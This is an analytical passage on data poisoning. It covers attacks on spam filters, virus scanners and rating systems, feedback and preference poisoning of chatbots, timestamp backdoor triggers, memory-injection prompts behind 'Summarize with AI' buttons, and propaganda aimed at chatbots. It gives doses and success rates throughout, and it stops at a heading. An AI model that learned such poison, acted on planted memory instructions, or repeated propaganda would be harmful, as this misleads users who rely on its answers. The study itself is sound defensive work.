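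Suppose the shopping assistant starts to favour one brand of shoes. The brand may be better, or its customers may write more reviews. The model may have made an ordinary error, such as confusing two companies with similar names, or some reviewers may have repeated an honest mistake about how long the shoes last. The assistant's recommendations would be much the same in each case.

The operator could retrain the model without the suspected documents and see whether the preference disappears. If it does, the documents caused it, but retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars and would not show why anyone wrote them. A company may have paid for fake reviews only to deceive shoppers, as companies did long before chatbots existed, and that would not be poisoning even if a model later learned from them. Evidence that the company meant to change the model usually has to come from outside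 the dataset, for example from payment records, a leaked message, or accounts that post only shortly before each data collection.

This makes it hard to say how common poisoning is. Cinà and colleagues write that several sources confirm it already happens in practice, but the cases they list are conspicuous ones, such as chatbots that learned to make offensive statements. An attack has to be noticed before anyone can list it, so such lists are little evidence about subtle attacks. Cinà and colleagues also cite a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning, but the survey doesn't show how often attacks happen. In medicine, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* reports success rates only from controlled laboratory experiments.

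The lack of known cases is weak evidence in either direction. If operators correctly identify 5% of successful subtle attacks, the chance that they would miss all of 20 attacks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. There would have to be 59 attacks before that chance fell below 5%. If operators identify half of all attacks, five would be enough. The empty record could therefore mean that there have been no attacks or that there have been dozens, depending on a detection rate that nobody knows, though it does not suggest that dozens are likely.

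Developers could estimate that rate by planting harmless poison in their own data. Zhang and colleagues suggest inserting benign backdoors at different doses during large training runs, checking which ones survive, and using those to test detection methods. A team would then search for the backdoors without knowing where they were. If it found eight out of ten, its failure to find any that the developer hadn't planted would be more reassuring than if it had found only one. But the result would apply only to poison similar to what the developer had planted.

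## Poisoning of systems that learn from their users

The training data of a system that learns from its users is easier for an attacker to reach than a language model's pretraining data, and poisoning it takes effect sooner. For example, when a user clicks "Not Spam" on a message in the spam folder, the operator treats the click as a label and retrains the filter on it. The retrained filter sorts the next day's mail, and users' reactions to that become new labels. Anyone with an account can add to the training data this way.

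*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail kept a reputation score for each source of mail, based partly on how often users clicked "Report Spam" or "Not Spam", and sent messages from the worst sources straight to the spam folder. The filter had to learn quickly from a few examples, because a phishing campaign could change its source and wording every hour. But such a filter may also learn quickly from a few false labels.

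Honest labels are scarce. Many Gmail users rarely or never labeled messages, and a large number hardly ever looked in their spam folders. Suppose a spammer's advertisement lands in a million spam folders and only 50 people mark it as legitimate. If the spammer clicks "Not Spam" from 1,000 of his own accounts, he supplies about 95% of the "Not Spam" labels. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers created thousands of accounts automatically and got people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups.

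When an attacker can influence training data cheaply, fewer decisions need to rely on the system for him to break even. The shoe seller needed 40 million decisions to recover his $2,000. If the shopping assistant learns from shoppers' ratings, and $50 worth of false ratings has the same effect, he needs only a million. He can also ask the assistant about shoes a week later to see whether the ratings worked, and stop paying for them if they didn't.

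### Spam filters

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. In their scenario, an organisation trains the filter on everyone's mail and retrains it about once a week. The attacker can only send email, and the organisation correctly labels all his messages as spam.

Their first, indiscriminate attack put a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words in each message, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to reject legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, the filter made so many mistakes that the researchers thought most users would gain nothing by keeping it. A user who turned it off would see all the spammer's advertisements. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, did more damage than the dictionary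 because it included slang and misspellings that people use in email.

The 1% figure understates the size of this attack because, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledged, the messages were enormous. At 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original messages combined. The researchers also tried a defence that measures how much each message harms the filter's accuracy before adding it to the training data. In a small preliminary test, it identified every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam.

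The second attack targeted specific messages. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids could send the customer spam that mentions his competitors, their products and their employees. The researchers targeted 20 legitimate messages, starting with an inbox of 5,000. After 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of a target's words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. With only 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

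The defence that caught the dictionary messages could not distinguish the contractor's messages from ordinary spam. It checked whether a message made the filter misclassify mail the organisation already had, but the contractor's messages were meant to make the filter misclassify an email that hadn't arrived yet.

An attacker may not need users to click anything if the operator labels emails automatically. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky poisoned a copy of their own model. The model decides which emails to hold back for a second check, and it learns from the verdicts of the company's main spam filter. The imagined attacker wants the model to quarantine a rival company's mail, so he sends obvious spam with technical headers that imitate the rival's.

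This worked only when the poison exceeded about 5% of the data. If the company trained on 100 million emails, the attacker would have to send over 5 million, and the company's monitoring systems would probably detect them. The researchers then gave the fake headers a timestamp matching the day the new model would be released. With this change, 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 emails, was enough. The timestamp acted as a backdoor trigger, and the rival's own email software added it to the rival's mail, so the attacker didn't have to. Standard accuracy measures hardly changed in either experiment. When the researchers set the trigger for a year after release, none of their tests detected the poison.

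These are all experiments, but spammers have also tried to poison a real filter. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reported at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Groups of spammers marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He wrote that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced groups do this.

Bursztein did not report that any of these attempts succeeded, or how much extra spam reached inboxes. The spammers may have kept trying because false reports sometimes worked, or because they took so little effort that even a small chance of success made them worthwhile.

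He does offer direct evidence that attackers respond to rewards. In his experience, many surges of new attacks begin when one kind of attack becomes very profitable. When the price of Bitcoin passed $10,000 in late 2017, Google saw many people use stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's computers. They were stealing computing time rather than poisoning data, but the payoff formula predicts this behaviour when v rises.

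### Virus scanners

Antivirus companies receive more new files than they can easily examine, so they share what they find. VirusTotal, a service owned by Google, runs each file it receives through many companies' scanners and passes the results to the industry. A company can save a lot of work by copying its competitors' verdicts. If many companies do so, one false label can reach all their customers.

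Kaspersky demonstrated this in an experiment it publicised in 2010. It gave VirusTotal ten harmless files and reported them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had declared the files dangerous, according to *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a Reuters report republished by iTnews. Dr.Web, another Russian antivirus company, ran a similar test. Its chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it sent clean files to a testing laboratory and said they were clean. Seven products flagged them, and a week later half of all the products did, although Dr.Web never had.

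The Reuters report, from August 2015, was mainly about a more serious claim by two anonymous former employees, who said that Kaspersky had spent more than ten years tricking its rivals into flagging harmless files. By their account, staff added malicious code to copies of common software and sent them to VirusTotal anonymously, hoping that rival scanners would then reject the genuine software too. They said Kaspersky wanted to gain market share and take revenge on companies that copied its work. They also said that it targeted Microsoft partly because many smaller companies relied on Microsoft's verdicts.

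Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". Dr.Web's chief executive also had doubts and questioned the timing of the story, which appeared as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. As a competitor, he had little commercial reason to defend Kaspersky, but his own company had run a similar test, so he may have wanted to defend the practice.

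Unidentified attackers have carried out attacks of this kind against antivirus companies. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code on many customers' computers. The company's head of malware research found that someone had added malicious code to a legitimate file, and the program then mistook the normal version for the altered one. His team later found thousands of similar files. AVG, another antivirus company, received waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years. Kaspersky said it was also a victim in November 2012, when it wrongly flagged files from the gaming platform Steam and two internet companies.

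Reuters had no evidence that Kaspersky was behind the printer attack, and iTnews reports that no company identified those responsible. These cases also fit the definition of data poisoning only loosely. Scanners often recognise malware by known patterns, so the attackers may have corrupted lists of patterns rather than a model's training data.

A later case is closer to poisoning. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a database of attacks on AI systems, classifies its VirusTotal entry as a real incident rather than a researchers' exercise and lists the attacker as unknown, according to the copy in PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks people's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform in a short time. AVID (2023), a database of AI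 vulnerabilities, adds that all the samples had the same compile time and that someone had used a code-altering tool to make them from one original file.

According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the entry, several companies began to classify the samples as ransomware even though most of the samples would not run. It also claims that the samples poisoned the dataset used to train models to recognise this family, but it names no model that became less accurate. It is also unclear who would have gained. The attacker may have wanted to confuse the scanners, or may only have been trying out the tool.

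*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) measured how false labels could affect models that detect Android malware. Developers of these models often label a file malicious if enough of VirusTotal's scanners flag it. The researchers hid a small piece of known malware in harmless apps, where it did nothing, and an average of about 20 scanners flagged each app. They then trained detectors on a dataset of 40,000 apps.

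When 1% of the training data was poisoned this way, performance fell by 15% at settings that allow few false alarms. To make a detector flag one chosen harmless app, Lan and colleagues needed to poison only 0.015% of the data, or about six apps in 40,000, and overall performance stayed the same. The maker of a competing app could profit from that false alarm. Lan and colleagues believe they are the first to identify and analyse this type of attack, but it closely resembles what former Kaspersky employees described 11 years earlier.

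### Ratings and recommendations

Online shops and app stores also learn from their users, and most people know that a good rating is worth money. Bursztein uses the term "feedback weaponization" for attacks that turn such systems against legitimate products or people. In 2017, for example, users of the web forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Apple's and Google's stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to get rid of a competitor. Some attackers buy fake likes for innocent people's content, hoping that Google will punish those people for cheating.

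The damage from a one-star campaign depends on how many honest ratings the product has. Suppose an app has 10,000 ratings with an average of 4.5 stars. If 5,000 people give it one star, the average drops to 3.3. An app with a million ratings and the same average would drop only to 4.48. A popular product is a more attractive target, but its rating is harder to lower, at least when the store takes a simple average. Bursztein does not report what happened to CNN's ranking.

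False ratings poison training data only if a store trains its recommendation system on them, not if it merely averages them. An attacker may not have to submit the false feedback himself. *The Like Trap* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which AI agents like posts and the system then shows them similar ones. The attacker planted posts in five stages, so that liking the early ones would lead the system to show the later ones. In the first 100 rounds, the agents liked many posts from the first two stages, and posts from the final stage appeared mainly after that. The pattern was similar across several language models, but the experiment had no human users, who might have become bored or suspicious.

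Some attackers only want to amuse themselves. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. The attack took almost no effort and immediately rewarded people who enjoyed embarrassing a large company. Tay's publicity made it a better target, though probably few people relied on it. It isn't clear how much of this was poisoning, because users could also make Tay repeat whatever they typed, which didn't require it to learn anything.

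### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use the ratings to train later versions. Each user can only rate what the chatbot wrote and is one of many people doing so, which seems to limit the harm any one of them can do. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether a single user could teach a model something false this way.

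The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up when it chooses the false one. The random choice matters because training changes a model most when it is about equally likely to give either of two answers. The attacker could not reward a false statement that the model never produced, and rewarding one that it always produced would change nothing.

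In one test, the false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" exists. The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. They tested it on multiple-choice questions without the instruction to choose at random. It picked the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure was 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?" The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60%.

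The attack also worked with false financial news, such as reports of a sudden stock market fall. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack and 80.7% afterwards. As in Souly's pretraining experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headlines 73% of the time.

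The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to what it had learned about the wag and the news before the attack. To get false answers 16% of the time, the researchers had to use 10,000 ratings, half of them from the attacker, which is a larger share than any single user of a popular chatbot could supply.

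Insecure code was an exception. With the original 200 poisoned ratings, the model turned off an important security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If so, the shoe seller might do better than someone spreading false news, because a shopping assistant can already recommend his brand.

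The size of the effect also depended on the training method. The main experiments used one that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These effects are much smaller than the main results, although the researchers call them comparable.

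The experiments did not attack any live product, and commercial developers may filter ratings in ways the experiments didn't include. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the instruction to choose at random, giving the false statement 43% of the time. An attacker could therefore get a leading model to produce the answers he wants to reward, but this result doesn't show that the model would learn from his ratings.

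Later work also finds that models learn poisoned preferences better than they act on them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models, with 2.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, on pairs of answers, 10% of which rewarded hostility towards AI. The models learned the preference, but it only partly carried over to the answers they wrote to new questions. This attacker could write the poisoned answers, which an ordinary user can't do. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only reverse existing ratings, and notes that the effect of such feedback on a model's behaviour is hard to predict.

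Some newer agents learn from feedback by rewriting their own instructions, without retraining. In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026), researchers poisoned the reference answers that one such system learned from. They tried four versions of the attack, once each. The system wrote rules about the trigger every time, but it kept the attacker's exact wording to the end in only one version. When the system also had to use tools, the poison did not last.

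There is little evidence about real attacks on chatbots' ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an AI travel agent that learns from false ratings to favour an attacker's flights. Even without an attacker, a chatbot trained on users' honest ratings might learn to flatter them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that users gave a higher than average share of thumbs-up to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leading them to act against their own values.

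The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What people relied on | Who stood to gain | Evidence | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpamBayes, 2008 | A shared spam filter | Spammers, or a company bidding for a contract | Laboratory experiment | Yes, in the laboratory |
| Kaspersky's test on its own model | Automatic email quarantine | A competitor of the company whose mail it holds | The company's own experiment | Yes, but the simple version needed millions of emails |
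| Gmail, 2017–18 | A spam filter trained partly on users' reports | Spammers | Google's account of at least four attempts | Unknown |
| False virus alarms, up to 2013 | Virus labels shared between companies | Unknown; two former employees accused Kaspersky, which denied it | Several companies' accounts of the attacks; anonymous claims about who did it | Yes, Microsoft's program quarantined harmless printer code |
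| VirusTotal ransomware samples | Shared malware samples and labels | Unknown | McAfee's investigation | Several companies labelled the files as ransomware; the effect on models is unknown |
| CNN's app, 2017 | App-store ratings | People who wanted to harm CNN | Google's account | Thousands of ratings appeared; the effect on the app's ranking is unknown |
| Tay, 2016 | Very little | People who found it funny | Tay's public messages | Yes, though some messages only repeated what users typed |
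| *LLM Hypnosis*, 2025 | Chatbots trained on users' ratings | Anyone spreading false claims or insecure code | Experiments on small open models | Yes in multiple-choice tests; in open-ended ones, mainly for insecure code |

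## Attempts to shape what chatbots learn: companies, governments and protesters

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated the figure on stage. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to CTV News, so the number grew by a third in about seven months.

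If each of these people followed ChatGPT's advice without checking it in one decision a week, the shoe seller would need less than six hours to reach the 40 million decisions that would recover his $2,000. Poisoning ChatGPT would almost certainly cost him more than that. Even at $80,000, roughly the price of planting 10,000 comments in a training set, he would break even in a little over nine days, provided his chance of success stayed the same.

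Sellers already pay to appear next to chatbots' answers. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI reported that use of ChatGPT's search had nearly tripled in a year, and that its advertising trial had reached more than $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. Advertisers would presumably rather be in the answer itself, since people know that advertisements are one-sided. Governments have a similar reason to want their views in the answers, because a chatbot's answer about a war doesn't carry any government's name, whereas viewers of state television know whose opinion they are getting.

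An outsider can try to influence a chatbot's answer through the model's training data, the pages it retrieves, or its stored memory (notes it keeps about a user for later conversations). Of these, only a change to the training data alters the model itself.

### Companies that pay to be recommended

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing web content so that chatbots favour a client. It can be harmless, as when a manufacturer publishes accurate specifications in a clear format, which helps chatbots describe the product correctly. But a GEO provider can also post invented praise for a client across many websites.

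China's state broadcaster investigated this trade for its annual consumer-rights programme on 15 March 2026. Its international channel, CGTN (2026), reported that companies were paying providers to make almost any product prominent in AI answers, and that some providers did this by publishing many promotional articles on major websites. For the programme, an industry insider invented a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, with impossible features. He used the Liqing GEO Optimization System, a program sold openly on a Chinese shopping site (China Media Project, 2026). He generated more than ten fake articles, and within days two AI models ranked the watch highly (Caixin Global, 2026).

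The chatbots must have found the fake articles by searching, because developers don't retrain large models within days after an article appears. BCCCI's *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, a copy of a China Daily article, reports that regulators and experts warned of "data poisoning", but it describes companies manipulating what AI retrieves. It is unknown whether any developer later trained a model on the fake articles.

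An invented watch is easy to promote in one respect, because it has no honest reviews to contradict the fake ones. But the models ranked it highly, which suggests it displaced some real products. The demonstration doesn't show how often paying clients get what they want, or how long the effect lasts once a search engine detects the articles. In an August follow-up, Caixin Global warned that the risk was growing sharply and that manipulated answers could mislead investors, whose decisions are worth far more to a manipulator than a watch sale.

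A dozen articles would cost the shoe seller far less than the nearly 8 million attempts he might need to get 10,000 comments into a training set. He could also question the chatbot a few days later to see whether the articles had worked. Reliance on chatbots gives him a motive to change their answers, but he will choose the cheapest way to do it. He therefore has little reason to spend money on poisoning training data while retrieval is this easy to manipulate.

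His articles may still end up in a later model's training data, since developers collect text from the web. If so, they might change what the model learns even though he never planned it.

### Instructions to remember a company

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence chatbots through the chatbots' memory. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

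Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries including finance, health and law. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes only ask the assistant to treat the company as a reliable source, but the most aggressive ones insert whole paragraphs of marketing copy. Website owners can add these buttons using free code that its promoters advertise as a "growth hack".

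The wording of the prompts leaves little doubt about what the companies wanted, but Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether anyone then got a different recommendation. It says that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour. Its most alarming example, a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, is hypothetical. Microsoft also sells software that can detect such links, which gives it some reason to stress the danger. Its count may still be too low, because it covers only links that appeared in email.

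This method can be profitable even on a small scale. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people click the button on the shoe seller's website, 200 of their assistants save the instruction, and each of those 200 people later asks for advice about shoes. If the saved note changes one recommendation in 20, he sells ten more pairs and earns $50, which may justify the few minutes it took to install the button. The incentive differs from that for poisoning because he has to get each click separately, so his gain depends on how many people visit his website and hardly at all on how many use the assistant. The underlying model stays the same, and a user who finds the note can delete it.

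### The Pravda network

The best-known case involving a government is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a new language model, reports that the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, when it had over 190 sites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network began in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, a figure from the American Sunlight Project.

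Few people seem to read these sites directly, which led researchers to suspect that the articles are meant for machines. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said that the network was deliberately targeting chatbots. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) quotes John Mark Dougan, an American it describes as a Moscow-based propagandist, who told a conference of Russian officials that by promoting Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that people close to the Russian government were discussing the idea, though it isn't a statement by the network's operators. The network may also have simpler purposes, such as appearing in search results or giving its managers impressive numbers to report.

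NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. Its staff asked about each claim in three ways: innocently, with a leading question, and as someone deliberately trying to produce disinformation. According to a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

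Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but some press reports described a different route. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) said the articles had entered the chatbots' training data. The audit could not have established this, because a chatbot that retrieves a false article during a search may give the same answer as one whose model learned the falsehood in training.

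In August 2025 NewsGuard again tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news, this time not only Russian ones, and found that they repeated 35% of them. Six of the ten repeated as fact a claim that a Moldovan politician had compared his countrymen to a flock of sheep. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that the overall rate was about twice that of a year earlier. Over the same year the chatbots had gained live web search, and the share of questions they declined to answer had fallen from 31% to zero. Perplexity had debunked every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of those tested a year later. The timing suggests that many of the errors came from what the chatbots found online.

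### A much lower estimate

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, reported a very different result. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each. They put every question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8%, cited a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim with some caution.

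Alyukov and colleagues compared two explanations for the citations. If the network had "groomed" the chatbots, its sites should turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. If the cause was a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, the sites should turn up mainly in answers to obscure questions. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known falsehoods that many journalists had debunked, and five closely followed details found only in Pravda stories. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to the NewsGuard questions and those based on Pravda details. The researchers concluded that gaps in reliable coverage explained the results better than manipulation did.

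The two explanations can both be true. Someone who wants to influence a chatbot has good reason to write about subjects on which it will find nothing else, just as the fake smartwatch had no honest reviews to compete with. Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the network chooses subjects this way, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a fair argument about the network's intent, but a user who receives a false answer is no better off if the network filled the gap by accident.

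The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues also bears more on retrieval than on training. A citation shows what the chatbot found in a search, but a model that had learned a falsehood during training could repeat it without a citation. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, judging by the study's percentages, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. The other 17 false answers might come from other websites, ordinary model errors or training data, and the study wasn't designed to distinguish between them. The researchers call the study preliminary and acknowledge that they could not fully rule out invented answers.

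### Why the audits disagree

| Audit | Questions | Chatbots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network, each asked in three ways | 10 | Repeated 34%, debunked 48% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims | 4 | Supported 5% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in current news | 10 | Repeated 35% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods | 6 | Debunked about 75% |

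Part of the gap between NewsGuard's first result and the Harvard journal's probably comes from how the auditors worded their prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated someone trying to produce disinformation, and Sadeghi told DW that such prompts were more likely to draw false information, though innocent questions did too. In a hypothetical case where chatbots repeated false claims in response to 60% of these prompts and 20% of the others, the average would be 33%. Ordinary users, who aren't asking for propaganda, would then encounter falsehoods much less often than the headline figure suggests.

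The auditors may also have counted answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. They add that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its rules for classifying answers, so outsiders can't check how much this affected the results.

The choice of chatbots only partly explains why the two studies' results differ. NewsGuard's worst performer in August 2025, a model from Inflection, was not in the Harvard study. But ChatGPT repeated 40% of the false claims in NewsGuard's August test and at most 3% in the Harvard study. Gemini did better than most chatbots in NewsGuard's test, at 16.67%, but worst of the four in the Harvard study, at 13.5%. The companies had updated their models between the two studies, and the two groups asked about different claims.

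Neither study used many claims, so a few unusual ones could change the result a lot. Each of Alyukov's 13 questions accounts for 32 of the 416 answers. If every chatbot had repeated one more false claim as true each time it was asked about it, the rate would have risen from 5% to nearly 13%. NewsGuard's August percentages for individual chatbots are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each chatbot got 30 prompts. A seven-point gap between two chatbots would then be a difference of only two answers.

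The most recent results are more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false claims that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The testers put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). They asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had actually shelled, and every chatbot corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false claims.

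NPR also compared how often the tools failed to challenge a false claim at all. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries shown above those results did worse, though they still rejected the falsehoods most of the time. People who stop using a chatbot will probably go back to a search engine, which may expose them to more propaganda. But the improvement since 2025 doesn't show that the trained models are free of propaganda. Many of the claims were probably too recent for the models to have learned about them in training, so the experiment mostly tested how well chatbots handle what they retrieve.

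### How the material spreads to other sites

A chatbot's operator can stop it from citing the Pravda sites, but the same claims may still reach it through other pages. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the network directly in March 2025, then began to cite the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the sites cited in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to posts. ISD, an organisation that studies disinformation, found 919 outside sites that had linked to the network's articles in the year to July 2025.

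Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a blocklist of known propaganda sites would catch in search results. Trained coders read 2,183 results in nine languages and recorded which ones supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist missed most of the supporting results, because many were on mainstream sites. Language models that read the text did better, but the best scored only 0.73 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of supporting pages a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The weaker models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it, which is a serious problem if the page is a journalist's debunking.

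These copies also matter for training because developers collect text from Wikipedia and mainstream sites. The network owns its pages, so unlike a spammer in a comment section, it can publish whatever it likes on them. In Graf's HALFLIFE study, filters passed about 5.5% of the pages they checked. If a web archive collected all 3.6 million articles and the same share passed, nearly 200,000 would reach a training set. That is a high estimate, because archives hold only part of the web and developers remove duplicates and often whole languages. Still, it would be surprising if none of the articles had reached any model's training data.

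The developers of TildeOpen describe flooding training data as the network's apparent main objective, so they filtered its domains out of their own data. To their knowledge, nobody had filtered propaganda this way for a language model before. However, the evidence they cite about chatbots' behaviour is NewsGuard's first audit, which doesn't show what any model learned in training.

### A contract for "GPT framing"

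Researchers have to infer the Pravda network's aim from what its sites do and from remarks such as Dougan's, but in one other case the aim appears in a legal document. American law requires companies that do publicity work for a foreign government to register as foreign agents and disclose their contracts. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a company led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, filed papers describing a $6 million campaign on behalf of Israel. Most of the campaign was ordinary publicity aimed at young Americans on social media, but the company also promised websites and content to produce "GPT framing results" in chatbot conversations.

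The filing doesn't specify how new websites would influence a chatbot. The chatbot could retrieve them within days, or a developer could later collect them as training data. It is also unclear how much of the money went to this part of the work, and nobody has published a measurement of whether any chatbot's answers changed. The filing is good evidence that a government's contractor planned to influence chatbots, and it shows that such a service was on sale. But it gives little reason to think Israel does this more than other governments, because a state that uses its own staff or hires a company outside the United States doesn't have to file anything.

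### Artists who want to be paid

The companies and governments in these cases benefit from the decisions users make, so they want people to keep trusting the chatbot. Protesters usually don't want people to trust it, and they benefit from the developer's losses instead.

Nightshade is a tool for artists who object to companies training image generators on their work. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago described it in 2023 and released it in January 2024. It can alter a picture of a dog, for example, so slightly that a person still sees a dog, while an image model picks up features closer to those of a cat. A developer who trains on enough of these pictures with the caption "dog" gets a generator that draws cats when someone asks for dogs. The pictures are correctly labelled, like the fish and dog pictures in Shafahi's experiment, but they are meant to corrupt a whole concept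 rather than the classification of one photograph.

In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt. This small number was enough because only a small part of a huge image collection illustrates any particular word. The damage also spread to related words. The researchers ran these tests in a laboratory, adding the altered pictures to further training of an existing model. A company that filters its pictures might have to miss many more altered ones before it noticed any effect.

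Nightshade's makers reported about 250,000 downloads in the first five days, although downloads don't show how many altered pictures people posted. In 2025 researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio published LightShed, a method that they said detected pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could remove most of the protection. Nightshade's makers had warned from the start that the tool was unlikely to work forever. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

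Nightshade's makers say their goal is to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that paying artists becomes a realistic alternative. Suppose a developer can license a million pictures for $1 million. Taking them from the web without permission costs $50,000 for cleaning, plus a one in ten chance that poisoned pictures get through and force a $2 million retraining. The average cost is $250,000, so the developer takes the pictures. If Nightshade raises the chance to six in ten, the average cost rises to $1.25 million and the licence is cheaper.

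The threat works only if developers believe it, and a reliable detector makes it less believable. If LightShed cut the chance of trouble back to one in ten, the developer would again save $750,000 by taking the pictures. Artists who only wanted to keep their work out of the model would still succeed if the developer discarded the flagged pictures, but not if it could clean them and train on them.

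The number of people who rely on the generator hardly affects this calculation, although wider use may make a failure more embarrassing and retraining more expensive. The artist can offer a developer clean copies of her work in return for payment, much as strikers can offer to go back to work. According to the theory of algorithmic collective action, a small group can have a large influence if its signal is unusual enough, so she may not need many allies to do some damage. She probably needs more of them to negotiate, since a company won't change its licensing policy for one illustrator.

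### Poison Fountain

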